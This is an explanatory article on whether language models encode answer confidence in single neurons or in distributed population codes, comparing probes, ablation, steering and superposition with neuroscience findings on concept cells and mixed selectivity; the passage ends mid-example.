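# Single neurons or population codes in how language models represent confidence

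## Neurons, directions and the different things called confidence

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It builds an answer by picking one token, adding it to the text and running again. A wrong answer often reads as smoothly as a right one, so researchers have searched inside these networks for signals that track how likely an answer is to be right. They have found many but disagree about their form. Some studies trace a signal to a few neurons, while others find it in a pattern across thousands of units, none of which matters much on its own. Neuroscientists have long had a similar disagreement about brain cells.

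Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "confidence" for at least four different quantities. A finding about one may not hold for the others.

### One question, four kinds of confidence

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) works through an example in which a model asked for the capital of France has three possible answers: "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1.

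*Output entropy* measures the spread of the model's next-token probabilities:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out, so high entropy means low confidence in the next token. The three answers start with different tokens. If each first token determines the rest of the answer, the entropy at the first token is 0.94 (using natural logarithms), not far below the maximum of 1.10 for three options, so the model is very unsure by this measure.

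*Semantic entropy* applies the same formula to meanings. A program samples several answers to one question, groups those that imply each other, and adds up the probabilities in each group. "Paris" and "It's Paris" now form one group with probability 0.9, and the entropy drops to 0.33 because most of the spread was over wording.

*Verbal confidence* is the certainty a model states in words or numbers, as in "probably Paris" or "90% sure". The model generates this statement as it does any other text, so it may not match either entropy. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, had 30 models rate their own answers from 0 to 10 on eight classification tasks, then compared the ratings with the probability each model gave to its chosen option. Across individual questions, the average correlation was 0.135. Ji, Yu and colleagues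 (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, compared how doubtful a Llama 3.1 model's answers sounded with their semantic entropy. The correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA and 0.05 on PopQA, both sets of factual questions.

The fourth quantity is an *internal signal that predicts correctness*, a number computed from the network's activations (its intermediate values) that tends to be higher when the answer is right. Researchers can obtain it without asking the model about its confidence, but they need a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

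The usual measure for comparing such signals is AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, so a detector can have an excellent AUROC and still be badly calibrated. For example, the answers it scores at 80% might be right only half the time. A detector can also get a good AUROC just by telling hard questions from easy ones. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) controls for this by comparing passing and failing attempts at the same problem.

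None of the four is best in every case. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, found an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of model and task, against 0.691 for entropy over the exact wording. But semantic entropy cannot catch an error that the model repeats every time, and such repetition is common in some models after training on human preferences. Mingyi Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and found that on 40% of the questions all ten were grouped as having the same meaning. Semantic entropy is then zero whether the answer is right or wrong. Token-level entropy still had an AUROC of 0.603 on those questions, slightly better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

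In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used internal signals to reach AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 on TruthfulQA across 11 models, far ahead of semantic entropy, but the advantage disappeared on standard question answering. The advantage over verbal confidence seems more general. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that internal signals had an AUROC 0.09 to 0.15 higher on factual recall and logical reasoning. Rankings like these are fragile, though. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the measurement protocol can change whether stated confidence or token probability looks better, even for identical answers.

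### How a neuron reaches the output

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which has 768 coordinates in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and adds its own result to. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which works on each token separately.

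A neuron is one entry of the hidden layer inside an MLP block. It has input weights w_in and output weights w_out, both vectors of the same length as the residual stream x, and it works in two steps:

1. It computes its activation, n = σ(w_in · x + b), where b is a constant and σ a simple nonlinear function.
2. It adds n · w_out to the residual stream.

The block's output is the sum of these contributions from all its neurons, plus a constant. Many recent models, including Llama and Gemma, use a variant with two sets of input weights. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that the activation of such a neuron can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so the neuron can subtract its output vector in one context and add it in another.

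After the last layer, three operations turn the residual stream into probabilities. The final normalisation subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. The unembedding matrix converts the result into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

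The size of the logits matters as well as their order. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, with an entropy of 0.83. Halving the logits changes the probabilities to about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 and raises the entropy to 1.02. The most likely token is the same, but output confidence has fallen. Anything that increases the divisor in the normalisation step can have this effect. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports final-layer neurons that change entropy mainly in this way.

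### A neuron's output is also a direction

A direction is a unit vector in the residual stream. Projecting a residual stream activation onto it (taking the dot product) gives one number. Every neuron has a direction, which is its output weights scaled to length 1. For example, in a residual stream with only three coordinates, a neuron with output weights (0, 3, 4) has the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), because the weights have length 5. When the neuron's activation is 2, it adds (0, 6, 8) to the stream, which moves the stream 10 units along that direction.

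The single-neuron and population accounts can both describe confidence as a direction, but they differ in how many neurons it takes to produce that direction or respond to it. A confidence direction might match the output weights of one neuron, or it might be the sum of small contributions from thousands. Elhage and colleagues note that a typical MLP block has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates. That many vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another, so some overlap between neurons' directions is unavoidable. Superposition is the related idea that models store more features than they have neurons by letting the features' directions overlap.

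Some papers also use "neuron" for a single coordinate of the residual stream, which is different from a neuron in the hidden layer of an MLP block. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour, so the architecture gives no coordinate special status. The MLP hidden layer can't be rotated freely in this way, because the nonlinearity σ acts on each entry separately. This is some reason to expect that individual MLP neurons could be meaningful, though it doesn't show that they are.

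### Probes, ablation and steering

A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a variable from activations. To build a linear probe for correctness, they record the residual stream for many answers, label each answer right or wrong, and fit a weight vector w whose dot product with the activation separates the two groups. A method that needs less computation subtracts the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right ones. Good performance on held-out questions shows that the activations contain the information in an accessible form. Success with a more flexible probe is weaker evidence, since the probe may learn the task by itself. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes the usual check, which is to test the same probe on a control task.

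A linear probe is a direction, so researchers can compare two probes by the angle between them. They usually report the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for a right angle. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found a cosine below 0.04 between a probe for accuracy and a probe for verbal confidence. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.007 between a probe for the model's assessment of a particular answer and one for how reliably it can retrieve the answer at all. These results suggest that there is no single confidence direction, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular by default. Two perpendicular probes can also give correlated scores if the activations vary together along both directions.

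*Ablation* replaces a unit's activation with zero or with its average, to see what depends on it. For neuron i in the last layer, Stolfo and colleagues write the average version as

x′ = x + (n̄ᵢ − nᵢ) w_out⁽ⁱ⁾

where n̄ᵢ is the neuron's average activation. If behaviour changes, the model was relying on the unit in that setting. If nothing changes, the unit may be irrelevant, or other units may have made up for its loss. In one experiment Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, averaged out the residual stream at a single token position and layer, and this only partly disrupted the model's stated confidence. They could not say whether other layers held the same information or another pathway took over.

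*Steering* either adds a vector to the activations, x′ = x + αv, where α sets the strength, or scales chosen neurons up or down. A change in behaviour shows that the intervention is enough to cause it, but not that the model ordinarily uses that direction. A strong intervention may also simply damage the computation, so careful studies also try random vectors of the same size. Ablating one last-layer neuron amounts to steering along its output weights by an amount that varies with the input.

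### Decodable is not the same as used

A probe can decode information that the model does not use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives a small, clear example. In transformers that process nested brackets, probes could decode the nesting depth, the distance between brackets and the most recent bracket still open. Removing the subspaces (sets of combinations of a few directions) for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, while blocking attention to the last open bracket ruined it. These interventions differ in kind, so their effects are not strictly comparable, but that does not weaken the null result for depth and distance.

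In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap in a full-sized model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They broke a truth probe down into sparse autoencoder features, learned directions that are each active on few inputs. They ranked these features by how closely each lined up with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False output was to it. The top 100 of each list had only 12 features in common. Ablating shared features flipped the output on 13 to 27% of statements, compared with 6% for features that only the probe weighted heavily and 1% for random ones. The difference between shared and probe-only features was smaller in robustness checks, at 10.5% against 5.9% over five resamples and 12.2% against 8.5% on held-out statements. The ordering looks solid, but ablating the probe-only features also flipped some outputs.

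Failed steering is harder to interpret. Ming Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, trained a probe to spot medical questions that a Llama model usually gets right but sometimes fails after long reasoning. The probe was 71.6% accurate, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class. Twenty-nine ways of steering along the associated directions corrected essentially none of the failures. Yet erasing the information lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while random erasures did no harm, which suggests that the model uses it. Liu argues that the direction overlaps heavily with others the model needs to answer at all, so steering along it cannot correct the failures without disrupting the model's ability to answer.

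Probes can also miss information that affects a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and found that swapping some middle-layer activations between images changed the count, although probes could recover little about the count from those activations.

All this limits what a probe can contribute to the dispute over whether confidence is carried by a few identifiable neurons or by a pattern over many. A high AUROC is compatible with a signal that sits in three neurons, one spread over three thousand, or one that the model never uses. The two accounts can be compared more clearly by how well they predict what happens when researchers delete units, change their activations, or test a detector on a different set of questions from the one it was built on. The better account may also depend on the kind of confidence, since a neuron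 that flattens the next-token probabilities may have nothing to do with whether the answer is true.

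## What a single-neuron code and a population code each predict

A language model could represent a variable such as "this answer is probably right" in several ways. On the *single-neuron account*, one neuron or a handful tracks the variable, and later layers read it from those neurons. Someone who knew the right neuron could read the variable from its activation alone. On the *population account*, the variable is a dense pattern over many neurons, each of which shifts slightly as the variable changes. The model could lose any one of these neurons and still represent the variable.

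The third possibility might be called the *sparse-feature account*. It accepts that the variable involves many neurons, but holds that the code is simple along a different set of axes. The model has a large stock of directions, each with its own meaning, and uses only a few at a time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, searched for such directions in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation vector x as

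x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is the learned direction for a feature, and fᵢ is that feature's activation. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the total size of the fᵢ, and the second penalty pushes most of the fᵢ to zero. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. The rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features may not capture a good part of the model's activity.

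If the sparse-feature account is right, an autoencoder should find the confidence direction without being given confidence labels. A successful linear probe can't show this, because it is trained on those labels.

Even within one model, some variables may have a single-neuron code and others a population code. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes that could use only a limited number of neurons, in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They found single neurons in the middle layers that detect French text or code written in Go, but detecting a particular compound word in the early layers took a combination of neurons.

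The single-neuron and sparse-feature accounts can also coincide. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied transcoders, which use sparse features to approximate what an MLP block computes. Many of the learned features had nearly the same input and output weights as one existing neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these "neuron features" made up 58% to 83% of all feature activations, depending on model size.

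### Superposition

The usual explanation for features that don't line up with neurons is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates it in small networks given five features to store in two dimensions. A network stores only the most important features when they are often active, but as they become rarely active, it stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

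Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case with three features and two dimensions. Suppose the features are "French text", "a number" and "doubt", and a layer has two neurons. The three directions sit 120 degrees apart:

- French text: (1, 0)
- a number: (−0.5, 0.87)
- doubt: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron responds to all three features, and the second responds to two of them, numbers and doubt. The features are unrelated and share neurons only because there are too few neurons. Each feature can still be read by projecting the activations onto its direction. For the "doubt" direction, this gives 1 when only doubt is active and −0.5 when only one of the others is. Setting negative values to zero removes the false readings.

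The scheme fails when features are active together. If all three are equally active, their vectors cancel and the layer's activity is the same as when none is active. But if each feature independently appears in 1% of inputs, two or more appear together in only about 3 inputs out of 10,000.

Confidence is an unusual candidate for superposition because some degree of it accompanies every answer, so it would constantly interfere with any feature that shared its dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that, for this reason, important features that apply to whole passages, such as the language of a text, may each warrant a dedicated neuron. The same could be true of confidence, but a network could also represent it along a direction that doesn't overlap with other features and doesn't align with any single neuron.

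In superposition, a layer responds to many more features than it has neurons, so its neurons must respond to more than one feature on average. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all responded to the phrase "social security" and also to many unrelated phrases. These differed from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination they observed. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, connect this to mixed selectivity, neuroscientists' term for a neuron's response to combinations of variables.

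A neuron can respond to unrelated things without superposition. Shi and colleagues take two features at right angles, one on each neuron, and rotate both by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the features are still at right angles. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that dictionary-learning methods, such as sparse autoencoders, can recover interpretable features even without superposition.

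### A thousand weak neurons or one strong one

An invented example makes the predictions about deletion concrete. Sort a model's answers into confident and unconfident ones, and take 1,000 neurons whose average activations each differ between the two groups by 0.1 standard deviations. If activations follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where d is the difference in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For one of these neurons the AUROC is 0.53, barely above chance.

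Adding up all 1,000 activations increases the difference between the groups to 1,000 × 0.1 = 100. If the neurons' noise is independent, the standard deviation of the sum grows only to √1,000, or 31.6, so d is 3.16 and the AUROC is 0.987.

A single dedicated neuron with a difference of 3.16 standard deviations would have the same AUROC as the thousand weak neurons combined, but deletion affects the two codes differently. Replacing the dedicated neuron's activation with its average lowers the AUROC to 0.5. Deleting ten of the weak neurons lowers their combined difference, d, from 3.162 to 3.146, and the AUROC is still 0.987. Deleting half of them lowers the AUROC to 0.943.

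Brain cells respond differently each time an animal sees the same thing, but a language model computes essentially the same activations each time it processes the same text. In a language model, "noise" therefore means the effect of everything else that varies among equally confident answers, such as topic, length and wording. These differences are unlikely to affect each neuron independently.

*Integration of cortical population signals for visual perception* gives a formula for the correlated case. With M identical neurons, a difference of δ standard deviations in each, and a correlation of r between the noise in every pair,

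d = Mδ / √(M + M(M − 1)r)

A correlation of 0.01 between neurons reduces d from 3.16 to about 0.95 and the AUROC from 0.987 to 0.75. Adding more neurons hardly helps, because d cannot exceed δ/√r, which is 1 in this example. *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance* (Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome, 1994) reports an average correlation of 0.12 between pairs of brain cells. With that correlation, the thousand neurons would have an AUROC of only 0.58.

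Having many neurons therefore doesn't guarantee that a population code's signal is robust to noise or very accurate, but it does protect the signal against deletion. Removing half of the neurons with a correlation of 0.01 lowers d only from 0.95 to 0.91, because most of the information they carry is redundant.

Correlated noise does this damage only when it changes activations in the same pattern as the signal. In the example, confidence raises every neuron's activation, and the shared noise also moves them all up or down together. If confidence instead raised 500 activations and lowered the other 500, a readout that subtracted one group from the other would cancel the shared noise, and d would be 3.18, slightly higher than with independent noise.

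It is still unclear how much this matters in real brains. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, recorded hundreds of neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice. They estimated that information about a moving pattern levels off as the population grows, and that tens of thousands of neurons carry 95% of it. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, analysed recordings of about 20,000 neurons per mouse and found no such limit. Correlated noise made the code redundant, but the noise's largest components were not aligned closely enough with the signal to stop the information growing. In language models, too, the average correlation between neurons matters less than how much noise lies along the confidence direction.

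### Pushing one coordinate or the whole pattern

The same arithmetic applies to steering. Suppose later layers read confidence by projecting the residual stream onto a direction spread evenly over 1,000 coordinates:

u = (1, 1, …, 1) / √1,000

Adding a vector of length α along u moves the readout by α. Adding α to a single coordinate moves it by α/√1,000, or 1/31.6 as far, which is about as much as a random vector of length α typically moves it. Making the single-coordinate change 31.6 times larger would compensate, but it could take the activations far outside their normal range and damage other computations.

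If the readout used only one coordinate, a push of size α along that coordinate would change the readout by the full α. In general, the change is α times the cosine of the angle between the push and the readout direction.

These results are about coordinates of the residual stream and don't carry over directly to neurons, since a neuron's output weights usually involve many coordinates. If those weights line up with the full direction u, one neuron can steer confidence as well as u can. Successful steering along a direction therefore doesn't show whether one neuron or thousands normally write to it. A better test compares equal-sized pushes along the candidate neuron's output weights, a randomly chosen neuron's output weights, and the full direction.

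A code can look much denser when a study examines coordinates instead of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units that would preserve a Llama model's choice between singular and plural verbs when they replaced all other units of the same kind with their averages. The sets were about 100 times smaller with MLP neurons than with the coordinates of the MLP block's output. With a better method for ranking units, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, and ablating them almost eliminated it. Grammatical number may be easier to localise than confidence, though, and 200 neurons is already more than most versions of the single-neuron account involve.

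### Why a sparse probe does not prove a sparse code

Many searches for important neurons use an L1-penalised probe, including the work on "H-Neurons" associated with hallucination. Such a probe chooses its weights β to minimise

prediction error + λ(|β₁| + |β₂| + …)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes many weights exactly zero, and researchers then examine the neurons that remain.

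Suppose two neurons are exact copies and the best prediction needs a total weight of 1. The probe could use weights of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) or (0, 1). All three predict equally well and have an L1 penalty of 1, so the objective favours none of them. A penalty on squared weights would be 1, 0.5 and 1, which favours the even split. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) proves in general that the L1 solution is not unique when inputs are identical, while any strictly convex penalty gives them equal weights.

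When two neurons are near-duplicates, chance variation in the data determines which one the L1 penalty selects. The penalty leaves a neuron's weight at zero unless the neuron's covariance with the remaining prediction error reaches a threshold set by λ. When one near-duplicate reaches the threshold, the other is very close to it, so a slightly different sample could change which one is selected. Zou and Hastie observe that L1-penalised regression, known as the lasso, tends to keep only one variable from a highly correlated group. *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) describes the selection as highly unstable under small changes in the training data.

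A sparse probe can perform almost as well as a dense one even when the code isn't sparse. If the mean activation of each of 1,000 neurons differs by one standard deviation between confident and unconfident answers, and the noise correlation between neurons is 0.99, a probe that uses one neuron has an AUROC of 0.760 and a probe that uses all 1,000 has an AUROC of 0.761. The other 999 neurons carry the same signal as the one the sparse probe selects, so ablating that neuron might make no difference to the model.

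*Random lasso* (2011) points out that fits to several independent datasets should select different members of a correlated group, so pooling the selections can recover most of the group. Gurnee and colleagues recommend iterative pruning, which means removing the selected neurons, training a new probe on the rest and repeating. Accuracy should collapse after a round or two if only a few neurons carry the signal, but hold up for many rounds if the signal is widespread.

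A probe may need several neurons even when the model uses single-neuron codes, because the researcher's category may combine several things that the model represents separately. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for different kinds of athlete, so a probe for "athlete" would need all of them. "Confidence" might similarly combine separate signals for, say, unfamiliar names and difficult arithmetic.

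### Four tests of the accounts

Ablation results are easier to interpret when the effect is large. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated single neurons that detect French, the prediction loss on French text rose by 8% in a 70-million-parameter model but by only 0.2% in a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The larger model has about 524,000 neurons, versus 12,000 in the smaller one, so other neurons may carry the same information, or the model may hardly use the ablated neuron. A large effect is better evidence for a dedicated neuron, provided that ablating other, equally active neurons doesn't do similar damage.

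The natural test of stability is whether the same units reappear when researchers resample the data or repeat the training. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders from different random starting points. With dictionaries of 32,000 features, about 94% of neuron features had a close match in another run, compared with about 9% of the other features. The low match rate for the other features is a problem for the sparse-feature account if its directions are supposed to be the model's own units. It is less of a problem for the population account, which doesn't predict that any particular decomposition will recur.

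Predictions about transfer to new data are weaker, because any probe can learn the wrong variable. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe trained to tell politicians' names from random words, which may only learn to detect people. A confidence probe trained on easy and hard questions could fail in the same way, whether the model represents confidence in a single neuron or across a population.

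If the probe has learned the right variable, a dedicated neuron should keep working on new questions. Under superposition, a small set of neurons may do well on one dataset and then respond to something unrelated in the next. Shabalin and Piotrowski found an example of this with 1,500 two-word phrases. The best single neurons detected the phrases with an average AUROC of 0.988, but in ordinary text their strongest activations almost never fell on the phrase itself. The strongest activations of transcoder features fell on the phrase for 75.6% of the phrases tested.

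Pooling many neurons can average out such unrelated responses. But a probe with thousands of weights can more easily overfit its training questions, so a small set of neurons might transfer better even if the code is dense.

Failing to find "the same" confidence neuron in another model is little evidence for or against either account. Liu and colleagues show that two networks can encode identical features in quite different patterns of neurons. By their formula, if two networks each use 100 neurons to represent the same 1,000 features, and each assigns features to neurons independently at random, their expected similarity score is only about 0.09 out of 1.

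| Test | Single-neuron account | Population account | Sparse-feature account | Results that fit both of the first two accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Removing a few particular neurons brings the signal close to chance; removing random ones does not | The signal weakens gradually as more neurons go, and no small set is critical | Removing one or a few learned features is enough, though no single neuron is critical | Removing one neuron has little effect: the code may be dense, or a few backup neurons may take over |
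| Steering | Changing one neuron works about as well as an equal push along the full direction | Most single neurons do little better than random pushes, while the full direction works | One learned feature works, while most single neurons do not | Pushing along a direction works: one neuron or thousands may normally write to it |
| Stability of selected units | The same neurons reappear in new samples | The selected neurons change while accuracy stays the same | The same learned directions reappear in new training runs | Selection alternates among a few neurons: they may be dedicated duplicates or members of a large correlated group |
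| Transfer to new data | The same few neurons keep working with the same weights | The full pattern outlasts small subsets chosen on the old data | The learned feature keeps working, even if the best individual neurons change | Everything transfers, because the code is redundant or the new data are similar; or nothing does, because the probe learned the wrong variable |

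## Specialised and mixed neurons in the brain

Brain recordings support both the single-neuron and the population account, sometimes in the same region. The debate between the two accounts began decades before language models, and researchers now apply several of its ideas to these models.

### Cells that respond to one person

In 1972 the British neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception in his paper *Single Units and Sensation*. Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* lists its five principles, which Barlow called dogmas. One is that the senses represent the world as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. Another is that a perception corresponds to activity in a few high-level neurons, each of which stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. Barlow also proposed that a high firing rate in such a neuron corresponds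 to high certainty that its preferred feature is present. If so, the neuron for a face would also carry the certainty that a face is present, and the brain would not need a separate confidence neuron.

The best-known evidence for such neurons came from epilepsy patients. For *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from eight patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. The electrodes reached the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for long-term memory. In a first session, the patients saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. In a later session, the team showed them three to eight different pictures of whatever had produced a response.

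A unit is the signal from a single neuron, or from a few neighbours that the electrode can't tell apart. One unit fired at all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, but responded weakly or not at all to the other 80 pictures, including those of her with Brad Pitt. It detected the seven solo pictures with an AUROC of 1.00. In another patient, a unit responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name, but not to other images of Catwoman. A third patient had a unit that responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. This patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house, so the unit seems to have responded to what the patient thought the picture showed.

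Of the 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different pictures of the same person or thing. Only eight responded both to pictures of a person or thing and to the written name. Neuroscientists now call such neurons concept cells.

### Why this is not one cell per concept

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that the brain has one neuron for each person. Some of their units responded to two different people, and the recording sessions were too short to test more than a tiny fraction of what a patient could recognise. They also argued that they had found effective pictures too easily. If someone recognises 10,000 things and each neuron responds to exactly one, 94 unrelated pictures would activate fewer than 1 neuron in 100. With about 47 units per session, most first sessions would have produced no responses to follow up.

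Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, used 1,425 units from 11 patients to estimate what fraction of all stimuli a typical neuron responds to. The fraction was probably between 0.2% and 1%, with a best estimate of 0.54% under their stricter definition of a response. The medial temporal lobes contain roughly a billion neurons, so a typical picture would activate about 5 million of them. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, each neuron would respond to between 50 and 150 of them.

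These numbers are rough. The true fraction could be lower, because electrodes miss neurons that stay silent and the pictures were of things the patients knew well. It could be higher, because some unresponsive neurons may have nothing to do with recognising objects, and leaving out half of them raises the estimate to 0.9%. The model also predicts about 16 responsive units per session, while the recordings averaged 8. This may be because the model treats every picture as independent, although many showed the same person.

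Even so, the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of millions for only one neuron to represent each person. It describes a *sparse code*, in which each neuron is very selective but a great many others represent the same person. An observer could identify Jennifer Aniston from the activity of a handful of these neurons, but deleting them would probably make no difference to the patient.

### What mixing makes possible

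Many neurons, especially in the prefrontal cortex, respond to combinations of what the animal sees, what it is about to do and which task it is performing, rather than to a single preferred feature. This mixed selectivity allows simple readouts to solve problems that they could not solve from specialised neurons, though it can look like disorder.

Suppose a monkey sees picture A or B in one of two contexts. In context 1 it should release a button only for B, and in context 2 only for A. This is an exclusive-or problem, so knowing only the picture or only the context doesn't help the monkey choose the right action.

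Suppose the monkey has two specialised neurons. The first has activity c, which is 1 in context 2 and 0 in context 1. The second has activity p, which is 1 for picture B and 0 for picture A. A downstream neuron adds them with weights u and v, and triggers a release if uc + vp exceeds a threshold t. It must not trigger a release for picture A in context 1, when both inputs are 0, so t cannot be negative. It must trigger a release when either input is active alone, so u and v must each be greater than t. Since t is not negative, u + v is then also greater than t, so any weights that meet these conditions also make the monkey wrongly release the button for picture B in context 2.

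Adding a neuron with *linear* mixed selectivity, such as c + p, doesn't help, because the readout could already form that sum. A neuron with *nonlinear* mixed selectivity does. Let m = c × p, so that this neuron is active only for picture B in context 2. The readout c + p − 2m now gives the right answer every time:

| Context | Picture | c | p | m | c + p − 2m | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
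| 1 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Hold |
| 1 | B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Release |
| 2 | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Release |
| 2 | B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Hold |

The two specialised neurons place the four situations at the corners of a flat square, where no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. The mixed neuron lifts one corner out of the plane, so a flat surface can separate the pairs. Another layer of neurons before the readout could also separate them, but it would need nonlinear mixed neurons of its own.

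### Evidence from prefrontal cortex

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, tested whether real neurons offer this advantage. They analysed 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw two of four possible objects in sequence and had to remember them and their order. In some blocks it then judged whether a second sequence matched the first. In others it picked out the two objects from a set of three by looking at them in the right order. The 12 possible sequences and two tasks gave 24 conditions.

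The team estimated dimensionality by counting the ways a linear readout could split the 24 task conditions into "yes" and "no". There are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible labellings. If a readout can produce 2ᵈ of them, the estimated dimensionality is d, with a maximum of 24. Specialised neurons and linear mixtures could reach only 8 dimensions: three for the first object, three for the second, one for the task and one for the overall level of activity. The recorded population came close to the maximum. To study larger populations, the researchers created artificial neurons by relabelling the objects in the recorded responses, so the estimate partly depends on assuming that unrecorded neurons behave like the recorded ones.

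They also removed each neuron's ordinary selectivity for one aspect of the trial, such as which task the monkey was doing. To do this, they altered the neuron's responses until its average activity was the same for both tasks. A linear decoder could still identify the task from the whole population, because a neuron can fire more in the recall task after one sequence and less after another, with the differences cancelling in the average. A search for "task neurons" based on average activity would have found none in the altered data.

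Dimensionality also fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. The identities of the two objects were about as easy to decode as on correct trials, so the monkeys did not seem to have forgotten them, but the nonlinear mixing was weaker. This is a correlation, and a lapse of attention could have caused both the mistake and the drop in dimensionality.

The result may not apply equally to other tasks and regions. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (2022) reports only limited nonlinear mixing in the two areas it compares, with more in prefrontal cortex.

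### The cost in generalisation

If a population of neurons represents each condition with its own unrelated pattern, a readout can easily learn any grouping of the conditions, but what it learns from some conditions doesn't generalise to the others. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) measure this generalisation by training a decoder on some conditions and testing it on others. For example, they train it to tell two contexts apart on rewarded trials and test it on unrewarded ones. With random patterns, the decoder performs at chance on the new conditions, even though it would do well on new trials of the conditions it was trained on.

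The button example shows how one code can offer both advantages. Suppose a readout is trained to identify the context using only picture B. The activities (c, p, m) are (0, 1, 0) in context 1 and (1, 1, 1) in context 2. Their difference is (1, 0, 1), so the readout is c + m, which equals 0 in context 1 and 2 in context 2, and the cut-off is halfway between, at 1. For picture A in context 2, the readout is exactly 1, so the decoder can only guess.

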